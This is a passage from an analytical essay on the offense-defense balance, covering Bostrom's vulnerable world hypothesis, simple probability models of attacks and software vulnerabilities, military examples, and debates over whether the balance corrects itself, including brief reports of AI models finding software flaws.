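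Recovery was probably easier in both cases than it would be after an attack, because no opponent was working against the repair crews and most of the equipment was intact. Still, the evidence from bombing and from these accidents suggests that complex societies can suffer sudden, widespread disruption without lasting collapse.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the claim that someone will eventually use whatever destructive means become available. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, civilization will at some point be extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world moves far enough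 out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. And human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

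In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that a few common materials are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Keeping this secret would be nearly hopeless, because other scientists would soon work it out. No government could confiscate all of the materials, either. Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew beforehand that making a bomb would be so hard.

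Even in this scenario, one attacker probably couldn't devastate civilization. Someone who could easily make one bomb would still struggle to make hundreds and get them to hundreds of cities without being caught. Bostrom worries that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. He thinks that the more destructive a single attack is, the less easy it has to be for the world to count as vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small bomb, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, one small group would be enough, and civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

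Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, capabilities that would make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

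He also describes how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. On an imaginary planet with magnesium sands and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, fire would be almost unknown. The inhabitants would have little reason to fear it until they had learned enough chemistry to start a fire, which could then spread across the planet. Nielsen argues that it is only slightly reassuring that nothing like this has happened on Earth by chance, because people who understand matter can find dangerous arrangements of it far more efficiently than random natural processes do.

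### A million people or a thousand

Bostrom's expectation that someone would act rests on the law of large numbers. If each of n people independently has a probability p of carrying out an attack in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 - (1 - p)^n

If a million people are capable of an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying it out in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. If only a thousand are capable, it is 0.1%. Over ten years, an attack is almost certain in the first case and has a 1% chance in the second.

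The one-in-a-million figure is an example, and nobody has measured the value for attacks meant to kill on a huge scale. The exact figure hardly matters in the easy nukes scenario, because with 8 billion people even a yearly chance of one in 20 million would mean about 400 attacks a year, consistent with Bostrom's guess of hundreds. For any weapon that is harder to get, the answer depends heavily on both n and p.

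The number of capable people, n, depends partly on physics. Nuclear weapons are rare because their material is hard to make, and treaties and controls add to the difficulty. The energy itself is cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no other group believed to have had one. Governments can also limit access to newer technologies. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Nielsen adds that destructiveness can depend on circumstances, such as whether people's existing immunity is enough to stop a germ from causing a pandemic.

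The probability p combines the chance that a capable person tries with the chance that the attempt succeeds. Some groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, have sought nuclear and biological weapons. Threats of punishment may not deter people who are willing to die, but policing can still stop them. If policing and technical difficulty stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 63% in the example falls to 1%. Attackers who need accomplices are also more likely to be discovered. If each of four recruits has a 20% chance of giving the plan away, only 41% of five-person plots stay secret.

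The argument from many actors therefore depends on more than a physical asymmetry, which would have to hold whoever the actors are. Bostrom's hypothesis explicitly depends on how well states can police and cooperate, and on what people want. Changing those conditions could require large sacrifices from the defender. Bostrom thinks a general ability to cope with easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would reduce privacy and freedom.

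The formula also assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea. Suppose that the million capable people each have a ten-in-a-million chance of acting in one year out of every ten and no chance in the other nine. Attacks still average one a year, with about ten in the bad year, but the probability of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year drops from 63% to 10%. Clustering helps if a single attack would be fatal, because the first attack is likely to come later. It hurts if a society can recover from attacks that come one at a time but not from ten at once, just as German cities recovered more easily from scattered raids than from the sustained bombing of late 1944.

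## The argument that attackers need only one gap, and the reply that gaps run out

The formula for the chance that at least one person attacks also applies to a single attacker who faces many openings. With 1,000 openings, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails and leaves a gap is 63%. To lower that to 10%, the defender would have to cut each opening's chance of failing nearly tenfold.

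According to one maxim, defenders must close every gap while attackers need only one. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, trace a famous version to the Irish Republican Army, which bombed a hotel where the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher was staying in the 1980s. After failing to kill her, it announced, "We only have to be lucky once." Economists call this a weakest-link problem, after an image of people building dikes around a circular island, where the lowest dike determines how safe the whole island is from a flood.

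Whether a defender has a weakest-link problem depends partly on what counts as failure. Arce and colleagues point out that the public often judges governments by whether they stop every terrorist attack. If voters judged a government by the total damage instead, it could miss some attacks without failing.

Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) models a contest in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defending is easier than attacking at each front. Defending is then worth no more on average than giving up, and the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

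### Finding the gap

The 63% is the chance that a gap exists, and the attacker still has to find it. An attacker with time to try only 50 of the 1,000 openings has about a 5% chance of success. The one-gap argument therefore holds only if searching takes attackers little effort compared with what defenders put in.

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one flaw a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds 100,000 flaws by Anderson's count, so there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (His inputs imply about 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance, which strengthens his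 point.) The attacker will probably get in with a ten-thousandth of the defender's testing time.

Anderson considered several things that might help the defender. If only 1% of the flaws matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred times as many hours, but that is still only 1% of the defender's. If a single improvement to programmers' tools removed half of the dangerous flaws at once, it would only double the attacker's work. The defender could also make the critical part of the system so small that testers can find all of its flaws. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the developers they want to attract.

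### The steps an attacker has to complete

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument on the attackers' side is that they need only one success, and one on the defenders' side is that attackers must get past every defense. An intruder may have to get in, install something and send information out. Each step could set off a different alarm, and a mistake at any point could end the attack. If an attack takes five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

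Both claims can be true of the same target. Suppose an attacker must pass through five layers of defense, each with 1,000 openings that each have a 0.1% chance of failing. Any one layer has a 63% chance of having a gap, but the chance that all five have one is only 10%. Layers help less if one flaw lets an attacker skip most of them. Lohn says this is more common in services that give users direct access to servers that also store other people's data.

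Retries can undo much of this protection. At about 3% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 22 attempts and a 96% chance within 100. If an attempt costs $100, a success costs $3,200 on average, which may be far less than the defender has spent. If an attacker can keep trying for free, the chain of steps only delays them.

But a failed attempt can hurt the attacker's later chances. If the defender has a 10% chance of catching the attacker for good after each failure, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to 24%. If the chance of capture is 50%, it falls to 6%. Lohn notes that failed attempts can also reveal an attacker's techniques and equipment, which makes later attempts harder.

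It also matters how far a failure sets the attacker back. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker who can retry only the failed step needs an average of ten tries at single steps to complete all five, while one who must start over after every failure needs 62. A defender who throws intruders all the way out makes them start over, like Herbert Simon's watchmaker Tempus, whose unfinished watches fell apart whenever he put them down to answer the telephone.

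The number of retries an attacker gets also depends on the attacker's goal. Lohn points out that some attackers need to succeed before a crisis ends, so a defender may only have to delay them. Others want to stay inside a network for a long time, and may need to break in again each time the defender finds and expels them.

Better tools could weaken the protection defenders get when an attack requires several steps. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. If such tools raised each step's success rate from 50% to 90%, a five-step attack would succeed 59% of the time instead of 3%. Automated defenders might also get better at catching attackers.

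### What happens as the gaps run out

Anderson's defender had found only a small share of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens as both sides search harder. They modeled the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's system, A the attacker's effort, and D the defender's. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left to find. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D), which leaves this share of the flaws unknown to the defender:

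(N - min(N, D)) / N

If the two sides search independently, each flaw that the attacker finds has that same chance of being one the defender missed. Multiplying gives the number of zero-days the attacker can expect:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N - min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. At an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of all flaws, so the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and to zero at 10, where the defender finds every flaw.

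Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation. While both sides know of only a few flaws, they are unlikely to know the same ones, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more ways in. In the later stage, saturation, the defender has covered nearly all of the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could try to get in), and few gaps are left. They call the whole pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If both sides put in equal effort, more searching starts to favor the defender in this model once each side has found half of the flaws.

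That may sound as if a defender who has found most of the flaws is fairly safe. The attacker-to-defender cost ratio tells a less comforting story. An attacker who wants one zero-day on average needs an effort of

A = N / (N - D)

Suppose a system has ten flaws and the defender has found five. An attacker who finds flaws at random needs two finds on average to hit one the defender missed, so the ratio of the attacker's finds to the defender's is 0.4. If the defender has found eight, the attacker needs five finds on average and the ratio is about 0.6. The ratio rises above 1 only when the defender has found about nine of the ten.

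In larger systems, the defender has to find an even larger share of the flaws before attacking takes more effort than defending. If there are 1,000 flaws and the defender has found 990, the attacker needs an effort of 100, about a tenth of the defender's. The defender has to find 999 before attacking becomes the harder task. Against a defender who has found 990, an attack that needs five zero-days takes about half the defender's effort. Layers and saturation therefore work well together, but where one flaw is enough, offense can dominate until the defender has closed almost every gap.

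### Armies, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A border has N points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it does best to spread its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on as few points as possible, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times the defender's strength there. By an old rule of thumb, B is 3.

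They illustrate the model with ten points and a B of 2, and define one unit as the largest force that can fight at a single point. If each army has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. At each of two points, the attacker sends one unit, loses 0.4 of it destroying the defenders, and gets 0.6 through, for a total of 1.2. With three units on each side, the total is still 1.2. With four it falls to 0.8, and with five nothing gets through.

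With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is just enough to stop a full unit. In this model, even an attacker with far more troops would fail, because no more than one attacking unit can fight at each point. A real attacker could send a second wave, but the model covers only one round of fighting, without reinforcements. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect, but haven't shown, that adding more rounds wouldn't change the basic pattern.

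The general idea dates back to at least 1960, when the military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops for a given length of front. If the defender has fewer, the attacker can mass against weak points. A model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that increasing the forces on both sides helps the attacker at first and then the defender.

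France fortified part of its eastern frontier with the Maginot Line before the Second World War but didn't extend the line along its border with Belgium, and the German plan of 1940 took advantage of this gap. Since money was a significant reason for leaving the gap, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. This is only a guess. France could have spent the extra money on something else, and a longer line might have had weak points of its own.

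The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 involved a similar contest over where to concentrate forces. The Allies used a long disinformation campaign to make the Germans spread their troops over many possible landing sites. This gave the Allies a large local advantage, but they still suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans, and one beach became so crowded that extra troops might have done little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the Germans could have defended every likely site more comfortably if both sides' armies had been much larger, and that the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland if both had been much smaller.

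They give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. Full coverage of a point must stop nearly all attacks there. The defender must eventually be able to afford full coverage of every point. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to get well ahead of the defender at one or more points. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

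Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about full coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptors, where each interceptor has a chance P of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship. If the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A missiles, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 - P)^(D/A)

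Suppose that P is 80%, Q is 50%, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles then produce 0.2 hits on average, 100 produce two, and 1,000 produce 20, so hits grow in proportion to the size of the battle. To saturate the attack surface, the defender would have to surround the ship with a wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way or destroy each other. A defender can still improve its odds by spending more relative to the attacker. Against 1,000 missiles, firing a third interceptor at each would cut the average number of hits from 20 to four but raise the cost of defense by half.

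Drones might behave differently. Defensive drones could hover in place and coordinate their movements, and a single one might stop several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that drone swarms will eventually favor the defender, and they expect growing swarms to help attackers first. Their analysis matters less if guns or other weapons stop drones better than other drones do.

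### Changing the assumptions

The reply that gaps run out depends heavily on the model's assumptions. This table gives the number of usable flaws an attacker can expect in a system that starts with ten flaws, when both sides make the same effort and one assumption is changed at a time.

| Version of the model | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
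| Defenders close 80% of the flaws they find | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Defenders close half of the flaws they find | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The supply of flaws is unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Both sides always find the same flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unlimited supply of vulnerabilities is the worst case for defenders, because nothing they find makes any difference to the attacker. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply is effectively unlimited. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for deciding what programs will do, including whether they will break a security rule. Checking every possible state of a program is also infeasible, because a program that uses most of a cheap phone's memory has so many states that writing down their number would take more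 than eight billion digits.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes the opposite view in *The zero-days are numbered*. It used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release in 2026. Mozilla agrees that attackers have had the advantage until now. Computers missed flaws that human experts could find, so an attacker could spend months of expensive work to find just one. If machines can find everything experts can, this advantage shrinks. Mozilla found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all.

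Neither argument settles the matter. Spring shows that no method can find all flaws in all programs, but defenders may still find every flaw that matters in a particular one. One repair can also rule out an astronomical number of dangerous states, so the number of states is a poor guide to the number of repairs needed. Equally, 271 fixes don't show how many flaws remain. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* treats the thousands of flaws that AI models have found in heavily checked software as confirmation that flaws are dense, meaning that there are always plenty more. But we would expect the models to find many flaws whether or not many more remain. It would be more informative to know whether equally thorough searches find fewer later.

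Even if the supply of flaws is not finite, it could be enough for defenders if each new flaw took more effort to find than the last, until finding another was no longer worth the effort for attackers. Spring treats this as an open question. He expects scarcity to raise the price of new flaws, which would give some people a reason to keep looking.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose developers add 100 a year, and at the end of each year defenders find and fix half of all the open ones. The number of open flaws then settles at 200 just before each cleanup and 100 just after it. If defenders fix 90%, it settles at about 111 and 11. The number never reaches zero in either case. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) suggests that intensive work can secure particular products, but that the world as a whole writes new code so fast that it adds flaws faster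 than anyone removes them. This seems a sensible middle position. Mozilla itself warns that if AI tools write code too complicated for people to understand, flaws may multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them.

Defenders also have to close the flaws they find. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed Mozilla's conclusion on the condition that defenders can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Spring points out that a published repair can even help attackers, who can learn from it and target people who haven't installed it yet. In the table, if defenders close 80% of what they find, the pattern still holds in a weaker form, and attackers keep two usable flaws even when defenders have found all ten. If defenders close only half, more effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker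 until there are no flaws left to find.

Some defenders may not want to fix the flaws they find. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency who learns of a new flaw in a popular product. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would allow operations against 500 million people in Europe and Japan. An agency that keeps quiet adds to the attackers' effort, even if part of its job is defense.

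The assumption of equal effort can also fail in either direction. With ten flaws, an attacker who makes an effort of 8 against a defender's 4 expects 4.8 zero-days. If the efforts are reversed, the attacker expects 0.8. Lohn notes that there are far more defenders than attackers and that defenders share what they learn, so a widely used product can have a great deal of defensive effort behind it. A small organization with custom software gets much less of this help. If attackers get a better search tool first, they find more zero-days in direct proportion to their extra effort, until defenders catch up.

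The model assumes that the two sides search independently, which probably overstates attackers' chances. Lohn illustrates this with a strong defensive AI that fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker will probably find something the defender missed if both draw at random from a very large pool, but it will have nothing to exploit if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that the flaws found by different automated tools will overlap more than those found by different people, which would help defenders at every level of effort. But an attacker with a different or better tool could still find new flaws.

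Finally, the model assumes that the defender wins whenever both sides find the same flaw. This may be wrong for hardware flaws, which can be difficult to repair, and it can also be wrong when the attacker finds the flaw first. If each side is equally likely to find a shared flaw first, and the attacker uses it immediately, the defender finds it too late half of the time. The results are then the same as when defenders close only half of the flaws they find, and an attacker who matches the defender's effort of 10 gets to use five of the ten flaws. If nobody adds new flaws, this can happen only once, because the defender has closed all ten by the end. If the system changes every month, the attacker gets another chance each time.

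## The views that the balance corrects itself or that no single balance exists

Weapons and computers have become much more powerful over the past few centuries. If this progress helps attackers more than defenders, as the physical arguments imply, people should now be doing each other far more harm. Some writers deny that harm has risen this much and conclude that the balance tends to correct itself. Others think there is no single balance that physical asymmetries could tilt.

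### Six centuries without a trend

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, relies mainly on a graph of the share of the world's people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although the period includes every major technological revolution since the Middle Ages. He asks why war killed roughly the same share of people in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

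He finds a similar pattern in computing. The cost of computing power has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s. Criminals still spread viruses and hold data for ransom, but they don't threaten a large share of the wealth online. The American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as fast as the economy and the online part of it. In biology, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much harm they do.

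Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects a new technology to upset the balance has to explain why so many earlier ones didn't. He allows that there may be a threshold that no technology has crossed yet.

The evidence from biology is the weakest. Reading a genome is only distantly related to causing an epidemic, and much of the fall in the cost of sequencing happened while it was still more than any small group could afford. The evidence from computing is hard to assess because, as a commenter on Tabarrok's post noted, states reveal so little about their offensive operations that outsiders can hardly judge who has the advantage.

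### Every attacker has something to defend

Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers and defenders are usually the same people, though he calls this explanation underdeveloped. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes invading easier than holding ground helps every country with one task and hurts it with the other, so it may not change the balance of power much.

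But the offense-defense balance can change greatly while the balance of power between rivals stays the same. Suppose the attacker-to-defender cost ratio between two equal countries falls from 3 to 0.5 in both directions. Neither has gained power relative to the other, yet each can now conquer its neighbor for half of what the neighbor has spent on defense, and both know it. Jervis thought this kind of situation especially dangerous.

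The explanation also fails for attackers who have nothing to protect. Wei Dai, commenting on Tabarrok's post, noted that someone who wants to destroy the world isn't also a defender. Another commenter, David Manheim, thought the explanation was plausible for much of the past but not at all reassuring about biological weapons. If past stability came from attackers having to defend themselves too, we have less reason to expect stability when attackers don't have to.

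Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, added that a record of deaths can't reflect weapons nobody built. Scientists have conceived of nuclear weapons far more destructive than any states deploy, but a normal government has no use for a weapon that would also ruin its own country. Fewer than ten governments have ever been able to make that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence about what a less careful owner would do.

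### What a death rate leaves out

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI, replied to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. He argued that war deaths don't measure the balance, and that the balance isn't a property of the whole world, as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is. Easy attack may raise the death rate by making wars more common, but strong defenses may also raise it by making wars last longer, as in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

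Another way to look for such changes is to examine how wars between roughly equal opponents unfold. Short wars with decisive battles suggest that offense has the advantage, and long wars of attrition suggest that defense does. The political scientist James Fearon proposed this approach in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first presented in 1995, where he complained that tests of whether offensive advantages cause war lagged behind the theory. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) quote his proposal in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*.

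O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States hold about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1%. If easy conquest makes states fewer and larger, this increase could reflect a long-term shift toward offense. But states also grow by settlement, purchase and voluntary union, so land is an imperfect measure too.

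Ben Stewart, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, listed technologies that clearly seem to have shifted the balance. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. Stewart thought Tabarrok's figures could show that the balance has little influence on how often people fight or how many die, but not that technology has no effect on the balance.

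The graph's logarithmic scale also makes the death rate look steadier than it is, because a tenfold rise takes up the same space wherever it starts. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With today's population of roughly 8 billion, that range is 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year. Even if the rate always returned to its average, millions of people could still die each year during the peaks.

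A worldwide average death rate can hide the destruction of a society. In a world of 500 million people, killing every member of a nation of 100,000 within a year would add 20 deaths per 100,000 to the global rate, which is well within its usual range. O'Keefe points out that many states have eradicated others. An advantage that will soon fade may be especially dangerous, because its owner has a reason to use it quickly.

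O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars were getting deadlier, but he later became less sure. Vasco Grilo replied that since the 15th century, the highest death rate in any 15-year period had risen from one century to the next three times and fallen twice. A few enormous wars dominate the totals, so a slight rise in the highest death rates is poor evidence of a trend. A reader of O'Keefe's reply on another forum suggested that the peaks partly reflect how many countries fight at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the global rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet.

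Grilo's point about statistics also weakens Tabarrok's case. Grilo quoted Aaron Clauset (2018), who found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. With data that noisy, a moderate change in either direction could easily go undetected.

Counting losses is also misleading because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them. Criminals might steal 1% of online wealth each year both in a world where strong encryption has encouraged people to put $10 trillion online and in one where weak encryption has kept the figure to $100 billion. The loss rates would be identical, although defense would be much stronger in the first world. Encryption has in fact become stronger since the Second World War, when teams of experts could break the ciphers of major powers. Now anyone can download encryption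 that probably no government can break. Without that change, people would do far less business online, and the share they lost to crime might look just as stable.

People can also compile a historical record only if they survive. Suppose that a thousand worlds each had a 50% chance of destroying themselves between 1400 and today. Historians in the 500 or so surviving worlds would all find no past extinctions. They would find the same if the chance had been 1%, so they couldn't use the record to tell the two cases apart. This problem is worst for disasters that leave nobody to record them. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be in the record, and the absence of one since 1400 gives Tabarrok some support.

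### Adapting, as oil buyers did

In 2024 Tabarrok gave a more developed reason to expect stability. He compared fears about the offense-defense balance with predictions, common in the early 2000s, that scarce oil would cause civilization to collapse. In his view, the forecasters projected rising prices but not how buyers would respond. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can substitute $150 worth of vegetable oil pays only $50 more.

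Defenders can find substitutes too. Accurate rifles allow an assassin to shoot at a president from half a kilometer away, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and protective glass instead of accepting more dead presidents. Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to a case in which $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy wouldn't keep losing carriers if any cheaper countermeasure worked. The cost to the defender, L, is then

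L = min(V, K)

where V is what the defender stands to lose and K is the cost of the cheapest protection that works. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of protection are worth buying.

This explains why losses stay stable better than it explains why the balance would. Suppose that destroying the carrier used to cost $1 million and the navy had spent $500,000 on protection, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the navy's was 2. Drones cut the attacker's cost to $10,000, and the ratio falls to 0.02. The navy then spends $100 million on countermeasures, which raise the attacker's cost to $5 million. The carrier may be safe from most groups again, but the ratio has recovered only to 0.05, and protection costs 200 times as much as before.

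The argument also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists. A state will pay for a president's armored car, but it may not pay to protect every mayor and journalist whom a cheap drone could kill. Defenders also have a harder task than oil buyers who switch to substitutes, because attackers look for ways around countermeasures.

The time it takes to adapt also matters. Bressler and colleagues describe how offensives on the Western Front failed throughout 1915, but new infantry tactics, tanks and better use of artillery made attacks much more effective by 1918. The Soviet Union suffered about four million casualties in the second half of 1941, but it had enough territory to keep retreating while it improved its defenses. France fell in 1940 before it had time to adapt. A commenter on Tabarrok's post gave the example of the Mongols, whose superior logistics kept them ahead for 60 years,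 and argued that it matters how long it takes to reach equilibrium and what happens in the meantime.

Defenders may also have less time as technology speeds up. Finm, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, tentatively suggested that speeding up both sides could favor attackers if some part of defense can't go any faster. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a defense takes ten days of technical work plus five days for people to approve it, the defender is ready with 15 days to spare. If attack preparation and the defender's technical work both become ten times faster but approval still takes five days, the attacker needs three days and the defender needs six.

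Someone who thinks the balance corrects itself can agree with Gould that destroying things is easy, and even that a new weapon may help attackers for years. But they deny that losses must grow as a result, because they think people with something to lose will respond. Their view is most plausible when the target is valuable, the defender can survive the first attacks, and the attacker also has something to lose.

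### Two balances for every pair

The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from the blog The Course Correct, argues that the basic mistake is thinking there is only one balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe had already tied each balance to a goal, a form of conflict and a pair of actors. The essay adds examples in which improving one balance makes another worse.

The examples involve three imaginary countries. The first, Countryland, wants land from its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. Taking half of Nationplace would cost Countryland three times what defending that half would cost Nationplace, a balance of 3:1. The balance for taking the whole country might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything. If Nationplace gets somewhat better at protecting half of its territory, Countryland may decide to try to take all of it.

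The two countries also have a second balance, with the roles reversed. Countryland is so exposed that Nationplace could seize half of it for a sixth of what defending it would cost, a balance of 1:6. The Course Correct multiplies the two figures to get the compound offense-defense balance, an idea it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

Since the result is below 1, the pair as a whole favors offense, even though Nationplace is hard to invade. The compound balance also helps address Tabarrok's point that every attacker must defend. In the earlier example of two equal countries, the ratio fell from 3 to 0.5 in both directions. The two changes don't cancel out, since the compound balance fell from 9 to 0.25.

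The Course Correct then says that both countries would prefer attack to defense, which doesn't follow from the ratios alone. If attack and defense each cost Nationplace $1 billion, Countryland's attack costs $3 billion and its defense $6 billion, so attacking is cheaper for Countryland. But if Nationplace's attack costs $1 billion and its defense $10 billion, Countryland would pay $30 billion to attack and only $6 billion to defend, even though the two balances are still 3:1 and 1:6. A compound balance below 1 guarantees only that at least one of the countries can attack for less than it costs to defend itself. That could be enough to start a war, since the other country has good reason to fear an attack.

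### A wall that makes the system less safe

Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which improve its balance as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance with Nationplace rises to 3:1, and both countries now have a reason to stay on the defensive.

The third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because it feared that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that less likely, so Countryland has made itself easier to attack by building something purely defensive. The Course Correct supposes that the compound balance between these two countries is now 1:50. It then combines this with the 3:1 balance by taking the geometric mean:

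√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24

That is about 1:4, so the system as a whole appears to favor offense.

The figure depends heavily on how we combine the balances. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favors defense. The calculation also omits the pair of Nationplace and Stateground. If their compound balance were 20:1, the geometric mean of all three would be slightly above 1. The Course Correct acknowledges that the right way to combine balances is an open question. One badly exposed pair could be enough for a catastrophe, whatever the average, and that is a better reason to worry about the walls.

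The example is contrived, and The Course Correct notes that Countryland might solve the problem by allying with Stateground. Missile defense is a more realistic case. A shield that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation that would follow a successful first strike. The shield's owner would then have less reason to fear striking first, and its rival would have more reason to act before the shield was ready.

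The essay responds to people who hope to reduce catastrophic risks mainly by speeding up defensive technology. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks decentralized and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. The Course Correct supports careful work on defense, especially in biology, but thinks people concerned about catastrophic risks put too little effort into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and stop them. It can also be hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

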